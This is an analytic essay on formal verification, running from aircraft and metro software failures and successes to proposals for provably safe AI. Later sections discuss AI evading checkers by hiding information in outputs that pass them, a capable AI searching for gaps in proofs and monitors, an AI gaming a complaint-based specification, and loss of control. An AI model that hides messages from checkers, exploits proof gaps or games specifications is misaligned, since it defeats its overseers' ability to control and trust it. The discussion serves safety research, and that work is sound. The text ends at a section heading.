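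The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits in all the tests, but the measured g-force exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept its own commands within the limit, but its model treated the aircraft's response as a simple lag that never overshoots, and the real response was more complicated. The model also left out wind and treated the aircraft as a single point. Singletary and colleagues say a safety margin in the commands or a better model could remove the overshoots.

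The results are encouraging, but they come from few tests. A system that failed one test in 20 would still pass 14 in a row about half the time. The flights also did not show how Guardrails performs with an AI pilot, which might find manoeuvres that a human would not try. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the specified limits ruled out. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

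## What the successes and failures show together

Together, the main failures described so far involve all five conditions that a verification result depends on. Where nobody had proved anything about the software, the third column gives the condition whose failure would have undermined a proof.

| System | Label | Condition that failed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, 1999 | Partly formally verified | Code outside the verified part | Experiment interrupted, spacecraft unharmed |
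| libcrux library, 2025–2026 | Partly formally verified | Code outside the verified part | Decryption failures in the Signal app |
| Image classifiers, 2020 | Formally verified | Program differed from the model | Wrong labels in laboratory tests |
| Lufthansa 2904, 1993 | Certified without known formal proof | Specification | 2 deaths |
| Alice, 2007 | Unverified | Specification | Near-collision, out of the competition |
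| Qantas 72, 2008 | Certified without known formal proof | Specification | At least 119 injuries |
| WPA2 Wi-Fi, 2017 | Partly formally verified | Specification | Attackers could read traffic |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Certified without known formal proof | Specification | 346 deaths |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Unverified | Environment assumption | Rocket destroyed |
| JetBlue 1230, 2025 | Certified without known formal proof | Environment assumption, probably | 22 minor injuries |
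| Lean's runtime, under lean-zip, 2026 | Partly formally verified | Trusted base | Memory error, found in testing |

Three crashes account for all 348 deaths in the table. All three involved certified software with no known formal proof, and problems with the requirements contributed to each crash. The only "formally verified" software in the table failed in a laboratory. But because the table lists only failures, we also need to look at the successes to judge how often verified software works.

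### Paris Métro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has no drivers, so software has to keep its trains apart. The line opened on 15 October 1998 and now carries nearly 820,000 passengers on a weekday, according to *Ligne 14 Heritage*, a history by the network's operator, RATP. Matra Transport, now Siemens Mobility France, developed the safety software with the B method, in which engineers build a program and its proof together.

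In B, an engineer starts with an abstract model of what the software must do and replaces it step by step with more detailed ones. At each step, a proof shows that the new model still obeys the old one. The last model is detailed enough for a tool to translate it into ordinary code. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, give an example from a driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport, whose software engineers developed in the same way. The track consists of short blocks, and the abstract model contains this rule:

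if something interrupts a light beam at either end of a block, or the block's detector reports a train, then the block counts as occupied.

A later model might store the occupied blocks in an array and fill it with a loop. The proof would then show that the loop never misses a block the rule covers, but not that the sensors work. If a train fails to trip them, the program can mark the block as free without breaking the rule. On the shuttle, people also had to compare the abstract model with the written requirements by hand.

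For line 14, engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B models, which produced 86,000 lines of Ada code. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), nobody found a bug after the proofs, either in three rounds of testing or in service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* likewise claims more than 25 years of reliability. But CLEARSY develops and distributes the B software tool, and the first account appears on that tool's website, so neither account is independent. A collision on such a busy line would be hard to hide, but engineers might repair a smaller fault without making it public.

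The 25 years probably also cover more than one version of the software. RATP has extended the line five times, and Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of line 14 in Paris* announces the end of a project to modernise it. If the newer versions had no bugs either, that is better evidence for the method than a single unchanged program would be, but each version would have run for only part of the 25 years.

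### HACMS: attacks on a drone and a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from about 2012 to 2017, gave its software a harder test by having professional attackers try to break it. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the attackers had six weeks at a time, with all the source code and design documents. They had to attack remotely, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

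They first attacked the original vehicles, which had no proofs, and found serious weaknesses in every one. They took over a small quadcopter in flight and locked out its operator. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved three things about the new version:

- It has no memory errors of the kind that attackers often exploit.
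- It discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

The third property does not cover jamming, which stops messages from arriving. After another six weeks, the attackers had not broken in.

The programme also worked on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots. Designers can rarely replace all the software on a vehicle, so the researchers used the seL4 kernel to separate the security-critical code from the rest. This time the attackers began with full control of the partition that held the unproved software, and in six weeks they did not get out of it. In one test on the quadcopter, they wrecked the camera program and the aircraft kept flying normally. DARPA repeated the attack on the helicopter in flight with two test pilots aboard, and it failed again.

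DARPA says that nobody has ever hacked the system, even in a public challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. The attackers' final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but also lists weaknesses that remained. An aircraft could leave the area that its software was supposed to keep it in. The attackers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had badly modelled its braking, the quantity b that the braking proof takes as given.

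Draper classed both as weaknesses in the specification. Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which the programme had excluded early on. Some arose because non-experts thought the tools guaranteed more than they did. DARPA's claim is consistent with this list only if "hacked" means something like taking control of the protected software.

The same attackers attempted to break into the vehicles before and after the changes, a comparison that line 14 lacks. But besides adding proofs, the researchers had given the quadcopter a better processor, a new operating system and checks on who was sending it commands. A team that made those other changes without proving anything might have gained much of the same protection. The partition test is better evidence that proof itself helped, because the attackers were already inside and seL4 was the main barrier. Still, six weeks is a short trial,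 given that twelve years passed between the WPA2 proof and the attack that exploited what the proof left out.

HACMS counts as partly formally verified. So does line 14 as a whole, because the proofs covered its safety software but not its sensors or brakes.

### A survey of 32 deployed systems

Line 14 and HACMS are famous partly because they went well. Huang and colleagues looked more widely for formally verified software in use. By October 2021 they had found 65 candidates through a questionnaire and a literature search. They kept 32, of which 21 were still active, and described 11 in detail. The 32 include CompCert, seL4, HACL\*, the airport shuttle and the shutdown software at Sizewell B.

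Twenty-two of the 32 teams relied on some unverified element, such as an ordinary compiler. Fourteen reported performance problems, and seven thought that an average programmer would find their method difficult. But four reported lower costs, and several found design faults that their usual checks had missed.

CoCon is a website for managing academic conferences. Its developers had proved that the core of the program would keep confidential information from the wrong people, but the proof did not cover the web interface. When a second conference used the site, a bug in that interface made privacy violations possible.

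A larger success is iFACTS, which has helped British air traffic controllers foresee conflicts between flights since November 2011. It has about 250,000 lines of code, and a tool automatically proved nearly 99% of the roughly 153,000 statements its verification required. The proofs mainly rule out errors such as overflow and division by zero, and do not establish that the program's forecasts of aircraft positions are accurate.

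Developers also have to keep proofs up to date as the code changes. Rechecking a small change to iFACTS took seconds, compared with three hours for a full run, and proving a large new feature of seL4 took less than 10% of the original effort. But Huang and colleagues found little information on whether other teams had verified their updates. Many research teams had abandoned their projects soon after finishing them.

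The sample leans towards successes because researchers usually publish the verification projects that worked. For commercial systems, Huang and colleagues had to rely on documents and interviews, often from the people who built them. All the systems came from Europe or the US, and none came from healthcare or machine learning. The survey compared them on ten criteria, including what each team had proved, with which tools and at what cost. The criteria did not include how many faults users later found, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the survey. In a longer version, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) avoid calling any of the systems "bug-free".

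### What a list of cases leaves out

Even a complete list of accidents would mislead without a count of the systems that ran safely. Suppose that 1,000 systems are in use without formal proofs and 20 with them, and that one in 100 of either kind eventually causes a serious accident. The first group will have about ten accidents, while the second has an 82% chance of none. It would therefore be unsurprising that none of the fatal crashes involved formally verified software, even if proofs made no difference.

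Failures also get far more scrutiny than normal operation. After a crash, investigators may spend years studying the software and publish its logic. Nobody does this for an aircraft that lands normally, so a fault can go unnoticed for a long time. Without the dive on Qantas Flight 72, the angle-of-attack logic of the A330 and A340 would look like a success. When researchers examined verified software that had caused no accidents, they found dozens of bugs, though mostly outside what had been proved.

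Teams also tend to verify software that suits the method. Huang and colleagues found that programs with simple inputs and outputs seemed easiest to verify, and that frequent changes caused trouble for programs that interact a lot with the outside world. Size also limits what teams can verify. Fisher and colleagues report that proving seL4 correct took 11 person-years, even though it has only about 10,000 lines of C. On the airport shuttle, the B method suited yes-or-no logic but not continuous calculations. A train also runs on a fixed track and can usually stop if something seems wrong. An airliner has no track and can't stop in flight, so line 14 is a poor guide to how well a proof would have worked for MCAS.

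A fair comparison would need similar systems without proofs, built by equally careful teams. An operator that pays for proofs will probably also pay for good engineers and thorough tests, and RATP ran its own tests on line 14. CLEARSY does not compare the line with driverless metros whose makers used other methods. If those run just as safely, line 14's safety record may be due to careful engineering in general.

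### How much failure-free operation would be enough?

A long enough record might make comparisons unnecessary, but for the most critical systems it would have to be impossibly long. Take the regulators' limit for catastrophic failures, about one in a billion flight hours. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT).

To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, engineers need a run so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

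e^(−T/10⁹) = 0.05, so T = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 billion hours.

One computer would need about 342,000 years. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, would need 171 years without a single failure. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, because an update such as Airbus's L104 can introduce a new danger.

The same formula can be used to calculate how low a failure rate line 14's record can support. If the line has run 30 trains for 20 hours a day over 25 years, it has accumulated about 5.5 million train-hours. With no failures in that time, engineers could be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1.8 million hours, a limit more than 500 times higher than one in a billion.

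Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, even running 10,000 copies of the software at once would take about 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers repair each bug as it appears, measure how much rarer failures become, and extrapolate the trend. They applied it to data from six experimental programs. For the first program, the trend would reach the target after 23 repairs. But each bug is rarer than the one before, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years. For the other five, finding the last bug needed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

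Running the tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. A program that receives one input a month might need just 16 days of rapid testing, but flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second.

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the question through an assessor's beliefs. Suppose the assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

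t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 25 years without a failure, the assessor should therefore put the chance of another 25 at only 50%. To put the chance of failure in the next hour at one in a billion, the assessor would need about a billion hours without a failure. Both estimates also assume that future use will resemble past use, and Ariane 4's successful flights were a poor guide to how its software would behave on Ariane 5.

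Testing can support weaker claims. About 3,000 realistic test demands without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that a reactor's shutdown system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Huang and colleagues give the target for Sizewell B's primary system as one failure in 10,000 demands, which would take about 30,000 failure-free tests. A team that grew to 95 people also spent four and a half years analysing that system's code and found no major problem. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

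To justify a stronger claim, the assessor needs a reason, before testing starts, to expect few failures. A proof can provide one because it covers even runs that might not occur for 300,000 years. But some of its assumptions have failure rates of their own. On the A330, even a correct proof that the computers could cope with any single faulty air data unit would have relied on Airbus's one-in-a-billion estimate for two units being wrong at once, and 28 million flight hours were far too few to confirm that estimate.

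## Do these failures count against proofs of AI safety?

Each system described so far does one job, such as steering a spacecraft or compressing a file. Some researchers hope to use proofs to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task. Their proposals range widely in how much they claim to prove, so these failures count against some proposals more than others.

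### From secure computers to harmless AI

The most modest claim is that proofs can protect particular software and hardware against attackers who use AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also want proofs for cryptographic protocols, blockchains and the computers that run critical infrastructure. These proofs would concern ordinary programs, and the HACMS drone shows that they are possible, at least for small systems.

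A more ambitious proposal puts a proof between an AI and the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, add three parts to the AI itself:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI acted on a given output.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks, relative to the world model, that the AI or its output meets the specification.

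The braking proof has this structure, with the equations of motion as the world model and d > 0 as the specification. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. The verifier can check each output separately, so developers do not need to understand the AI that produced it, much as in the simplex design.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, causal models that experts have audited, or a simplification of physics that somebody has proved sound. A specification might be a few hand-written rules about one machine or, at the most ambitious, a complete account of everything people want. "Guaranteed safe" can therefore describe both a car with a proved braking rule and a general assistant with a formal definition of harm.

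The strongest claim is that a proof can show a whole AI system to be harmless. Tegmark and Omohundro want every AGI to consist of code that comes with a machine-checkable proof, on hardware that runs nothing else. An owner could require, for example, that the AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". Drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without proofs of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to guaranteed control, and in 2023 they thought it would soon be technically feasible.

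### ARIA turns to cybersecurity

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. David Dalrymple was its first director, and Nora Ammann has since taken over. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised thesis, the original plan aimed to run AI under mathematical guarantees in business and safety-critical work, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

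In late 2025 ARIA cancelled a phase that would have developed specialised AI models for the purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably learn the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA made this change because the plan had relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

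In effect, ARIA has moved from checking what an AI does to protecting other systems from AI. It gives speed and politics as its reasons, so the change isn't evidence that proofs about physical systems had failed. Energy, transport and medical devices remain on its list for later. But the kind of work it chose to do first also has the best record. Ammann cites HACMS to show that the approach is possible in principle, and Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

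### The sceptical argument

Doubts about provably safe AGI are older than these proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was "quite unconvinced" that it was even feasible. The failures of verified and certified software allow a more specific argument:

1. When verified systems failed, the cause lay in something the proofs had left out.
2. A proof about advanced AI in an open setting will have to leave out more.
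3. An attacker or a capable AI can search for the omissions, whereas ordinary software runs into them by chance.
4. The first failure may be impossible to undo.

The sceptic concludes that no proof could justify giving such a system real power. Much of this reasoning comes from Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to both.

### Moving the problem into the assumptions

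The record supports the premise about omissions. In the studies of verified compilers and libraries, no running code broke a property that somebody had proved and checked. Dickson, whom Ammann quotes, gives a similar example. Engineers had a formal guarantee that the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software was free of certain internal faults, but the guarantee didn't cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer.

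Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for randomised software testing, applies the point to guaranteed safe AI in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that supplying a world model and a specification does not solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list the specific dangers and ask directly why each would or would not occur.

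But moving the problem can be progress, because reviewers can then focus on the specification and the assumptions, which Ammann thinks people need to understand and audit most carefully.

Testing also relies on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely. That record is little evidence of how safe the car will be next year if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. They also note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They argue that any strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

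This is a reason not to replace proof with testing, but a proof is still not sufficient, because its assumptions can be false even when they are written down. Airbus's safety analysis for the A330 overlooked the cause of the dive on Qantas Flight 72.

### Specifying harm

Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require an extremely detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the people who follow it. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then someone would have to extract the chatbot's beliefs from its neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues set out these difficulties themselves, and add that simple substitutes for harm can fail once an AI optimises for them. For instance, if the specification limits the number of complaints,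 an AI can satisfy it by making the complaint form hard to find.

Automatic translation from ordinary language into logic does not yet help much. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that such translations usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning. Verification that relies on them can therefore give false assurance.

The best reply is to narrow the specification. Ammann would specify only the states that one system must avoid in one setting, not human values as a whole. Ammann accepts that chatbots are a poor fit because language is too open a domain, and suggests electrical grids, supply chains and research processes instead. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. For example, engineers can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define how a pedestrian looks to a camera.

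Requirements for a narrow task have fewer cases to miss, so this reply may be enough for some narrow tasks. Even narrow requirements can miss a case, though. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX had a single narrow job, and its requirements still left out repeated activation by a faulty sensor.

### Models that bound the world without predicting it

Dickson objects that any guarantee will cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Ammann replies that a model can be inexact and still true. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees does not predict the temperature, but the bound may be all that a safety proof needs. Such a model is a sound over-approximation: it includes everything that can happen, along with some things that cannot. Engineers can model people the same way, by listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and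 having the verifier check every possibility.

This is a good answer if the bounds are tight enough to be useful. Loose bounds rule out too many actions. For example, a model in which any pedestrian may run at 10 m/s in any direction needs no account of pedestrians' psychology, but a car that had to be safe under it could hardly move through a crowded street. Somebody also has to show that the bounds are sound. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind whose engineers modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three imaginary springs. The robot beats most people, which shows that simple models can be useful, but its model has no certified limit on its error, so it doesn't show that they can be sound.

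DNA synthesis is a harder test for safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving every product safe for humans would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since nobody knows what much of the RNA in the human body does. Ammann replied that infection could be ruled out without simulating a body, by checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This means modelling how those proteins interact with the proteins on the cell's surface. The check would also block some useful gene therapies.

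Ammann admits that even this guarantee is too hard at present. It also replaces "safe for humans" with "unable to enter human cells", so a virus that destroys wheat could pass. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a much easier guarantee, a machine that provably cannot make any pathogen on a given list. That would be worth having, although it would not rule out pathogens missing from the list.

Goertzel raised a more philosophical worry, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems to be the least serious difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that the specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. None of the recorded failures came from a mistake in fundamental physics.

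### How large a network can anyone verify?

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe an annual competition that measures what neural network verifiers can do. Each task pairs a network with a property, and the verifier must prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The networks vary greatly in their number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

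| Property to prove | Parameters |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier, keeps its answer when some or all pixels change slightly | 138 million |
| A small vision transformer keeps its answer when pixels change slightly | 68,000–76,000 |
| A plan for a power grid stays close to the grid's limits when demand varies slightly | 4,000–680,000 |
| ACAS Xu gives suitable collision-avoidance advice in stated situations | 13,000 |
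| A classifier gives a reworded sentence the same label | 4,000 |
| A controller keeps a small simulated system safe or stable | 275–4,000 |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, 1,982 of them by proof. Its total score was too high for it to have failed every task in any group, so it must have settled some of the VGG-16 tasks, by proof or counterexample.

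The properties proved about the largest networks are the weakest. A result about VGG-16 covers only one photograph and small changes to it. The properties that cover every state of a physical system involve at most a few thousand parameters and up to six variables. Some tasks are also easier than their names suggest. The vision transformers are deliberately small, with only two or three layers, and they label only about 60% of pictures correctly.

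A proof about a language system may cover only a small part of it. In the sentence classifier, one model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then labels the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. The proof covers only the small network, and it does not apply if the first model turns a new wording into an unexpected list.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. One such network labeled 84% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer robust for 66%. For a network trained to withstand pixel changes four times as large, the figures fell to 57% and 35%.

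Hatfield-Dodds concludes that the weights of language models are "completely intractable" to reason about, since even a very small model has a few billion parameters, and that proofs that ignore rounding would be irrelevant anyway. A model with three billion parameters is more than 20 times the size of VGG-16. Size alone might not remain an obstacle for long, but nobody has formally specified a property of such a model that would amount to good behaviour.

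### Designing systems so that they can be proved

Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree about the networks, which they find "far too messy" to verify, so they propose not deploying them. They argue that neural networks are good at learning, but that once a network has found a useful method, ordinary code can carry it out just as well. An AI could write that code directly, or researchers could extract it from the network by studying how it works internally. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that networks will be able to turn more of their knowledge into code as they become more intelligent.

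Designing software so that it can be proved also answers the objection that logic limits what can be verified. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any sound verification system has limits that more computing power cannot remove, because individual cases can contain more information than the formal system can handle. But engineers can reject what they cannot prove and build something simpler, as the makers of seL4 and the driverless Paris Métro did, so they do not have to verify every possible case.

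The weak point is that the simpler system may not be able to do the job. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicit software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep deploying neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro also admit that an AI might already have to be an AGI to convert all its own knowledge into code, which would mean the danger they want to prevent had already arrived.

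Checking the network's outputs instead of verifying the network itself avoids this difficulty, but somebody must be able to recognise a safe output. This is easy for a braking command and much harder for a 50-page business plan or a new drug.

### When something searches for the gap

The A330's flaw caused only one dive in 28 million flight hours, but someone who knew the logic and controlled one air data unit could have caused another at will. A low failure rate in normal use is therefore weak evidence of safety against an opponent. Engineers' models of bridges are also approximations, but the wind doesn't target a bridge's weakest points as an opponent would.

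Tegmark and Omohundro use the same observation to argue for proof. Kurt Gödel proved that every statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful hostile AI may well find out how. This inference is fair for a machine that engineers have described completely, although the proof could be too long for anyone to find.

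A proof shows only that something is impossible in its model, so Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that even a superintelligence "can't do what is provably impossible" applies to a real system only if the proof's assumptions hold there. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which exploited bugs in two proof checkers at once, shows that a deliberate search can also find flaws in the software trusted to check proofs.

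Attackers can look for mistakes in ordinary software and in everything around it, but proving the software correct leaves them only what is around it. The HACMS attackers, for example, failed to get out of the partition that held the unproved software. Tegmark and Omohundro would also prove properties of the hardware and use sensors that erase secret keys if anyone tampers with it. Each layer removes some gaps but adds assumptions, for example about which attacks the sensors can detect.

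An AI whose outputs must pass a checker might also hide something harmful in an output that passes. Ammann proposes proving that only one answer is acceptable. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,000 answers would pass, the choice among them can convey about 10 bits. At one answer every five minutes, that is about 2,900 bits a day, enough for a few hundred characters of text. Where uniqueness is impractical, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the AI's choices can convey, but this limit would not prevent harm that every acceptable answer would cause.

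Runtime monitors, another defence, can check whether observations still fit the world model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls monitoring the most mature approach for language-model agents, and the only one with demonstrated use in production. But monitoring's guarantees cover only one step or a short sequence of steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably make the completed task safe.

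### When there may be no second attempt

After most of the failures in the record, engineers could correct the mistake and try again. Tegmark and Omohundro write that losing control of a superintelligent AI would arguably be "humanity's worst mistake ever". If people could no longer switch off or change such a system, they would have no chance to revise its specification.

One reply is to limit how long each guarantee has to hold. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. They also give a simple bound. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

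(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a system makes a decision every five minutes and ε is one in a million, the bound is 99.97% for a day, about 90% for a year and about 35% for ten years. The guarantee is stronger for a short period, but ten years of operation still consist of many short periods. Dividing the operation this way helps only if people compare the model with what happened after each period and correct it before the next. Even then, it works only for errors that show up before they do irreversible damage.

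ε is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that the model is wrong no more than once in a million decisions, engineers would need about three million decisions without an error, which would take 28 years at this pace. Under attack, ε would no longer be a stable rate, because the attacker would choose the steps at which the model is wrong.

Ammann also limits the approach to AI systems that may be too dangerous for people to deal with directly but cannot discover and exploit new physical principles on their own. Ammann writes that guaranteed safe AI is a way to contain such a system and still get useful work from it, without trying to change the system's goals. Tegmark and Omohundro do not exclude superintelligence.

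The possibility of an irreversible failure is at least as strong an objection to testing as to proof, because developers who rely on testing have to find failures to learn from them. It is a reason not to deploy a system whose safety depends on an unchecked assumption, whichever method its developers used.

The sceptical argument succeeds against the claim that a proof could guarantee that a general AI is harmless in the open world. Such a proof would need a definition of harm and a sound model of society, and nobody has either. The argument is much weaker against proofs that particular software is secure, where the specification is short and attackers have already tested the results. For an AI whose output must pass a checker, the argument's strength depends on the task.

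### An AI controller for a power grid

Ammann considers electrical grids a good fit for guaranteed safe AI. Suppose a town gets its electricity from a local power station, which can produce up to 60 megawatts (MW), and from two lines that can each carry 50 MW. Every five minutes a neural network takes the town's demand, R, as input and sets the station's output, g. The lines supply the rest. The specification requires that neither line ever carry more than 50 MW, even if the other fails.

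A cautious world model does not forecast demand. It assumes only that demand will stay within 5 MW of the latest reading until the next decision. At worst the lines then have to supply R + 5 − g, and if one has failed, the other carries it all. So a command is safe when

R + 5 − g ≤ 50, which means g ≥ R − 45.

When the demand reading is 95 MW, the station must produce at least 50 MW. If the network proposes 40 MW, the two lines have to supply the other 55 MW at the current demand. They can carry that together, but if one failed, the other would be overloaded. The checker therefore rejects the proposal, and a simple backup rule sets the station's output, g, to 50 MW.

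The check is one subtraction and one comparison, so it works the same way for a network with a thousand parameters or a trillion. But when the reading is above 105 MW, the station cannot produce enough power, and every command fails the check. The specification must then state whom to disconnect, which is as much a political decision as a technical one.

Real grids have thousands of lines and obey more complicated equations. The competition's power-grid tasks, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, use networks that predict a whole plan for a grid. A verifier checks four things about the plan:

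- The power entering and leaving each junction balances.
- No line carries more than its limit.
- Each generator stays within its range.
- Voltages stay within theirs.

The check allows small violations and covers demand close to one known, workable pattern. The people who proposed the tasks say the variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

These tasks concern single plans, and a grid also moves between decisions. When a line fails, generators speed up or slow down, and the disturbance can grow until equipment disconnects itself. Ammann writes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable "may not be tractable". The alternative is to train a second network to produce a certificate. The classic example is a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state of the system a number, zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If a checker can confirm that

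V(next state) < V(current state)

for every state in a region except the desired one, and that the system cannot leave the region, then disturbances there cannot keep growing. It may be hard to find a suitable V, but checking one is much easier. One of the competition's tasks of this kind concerns a drone that moves in two dimensions. Its controller and certificate together have 275 parameters, and the physics is itself a small neural network trained to imitate the drone. That is a long way from a national grid.

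| Claim about the controller | What the proof would assume | Could a proof support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The checker never passes a command below R − 45 or above 60 MW | The compiler and processor work | Yes, with established methods |
| Nobody can send commands without valid credentials | The cryptography is sound and the keys stay secret | Yes, for the proved software |
| No line exceeds 50 MW before the next decision, even if one fails | Readings are right, the station obeys, demand changes by at most 5 MW | Yes, as long as the assumptions hold |
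| The network keeps the grid stable | The model of the grid's motion is sound | For small simulated systems so far |
| The AI never harms anyone | A definition of harm and a sound model of everyone the grid affects | No |

An attacker could target the third row by switching on 10,000 hijacked water heaters of 1.5 kilowatts each, which would add 15 MW to demand within seconds. If the demand reading was 95 MW and the station was producing 50 MW, the two lines would have to supply 60 MW, and if one failed, the other would be overloaded. A monitor could detect that demand had left the permitted range, but a backup would help only if the station could increase its output before the remaining line overheated.

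The 5 MW limit can also become false without an attacker. If the town's residents buy electric cars and set them all to start charging at midnight, demand may jump by more than 5 MW every night. The grid's operator would have to notice the change and revise the model, as engineers should have done when they reused Ariane 4's software on the faster Ariane 5.

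## Whether cheap proofs written by AI remove the causes of failure

Some of the gaps in verification existed partly because proofs took so much work. The group that checked part of the Remote Agent in 1997 lacked the resources to check the rest, and few teams had the resources to redo a proof after every update. AI has since greatly reduced the work a proof requires. That removes some causes of failure, but others had little to do with how much work proofs took.

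### From 20 person-years to a few months

The seL4 kernel is the usual benchmark for verification effort. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, put the effort at about two person-years to build the kernel and 20 to verify it. Fisher and colleagues give 11 person-years for the proof, but that leaves out about nine spent on general tools and proof libraries. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, so at 20 person-years, one person verified roughly 435 lines a year.

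In an early trial, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Anthropic's coding agent completed many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. In July 2025 a blockchain team spent four person-weeks proving by hand that every transaction its network accepts can pay its fees. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* suggests that agents could now do more than 95% of that proof. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes an AI translation of all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with a proof that the translation is correct. The work took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand.

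The closest match to seL4 is xv6, a small operating system for teaching, whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents helped to verify it in 102 days, starting from a bare idea. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, and the work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. Even ten people working full time would have spent less than three person-years on it. The seL4 team had to invent many of its methods, so AI doesn't account for all of the difference in effort.

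### What Anthropic and Theorem proved about 123 libraries

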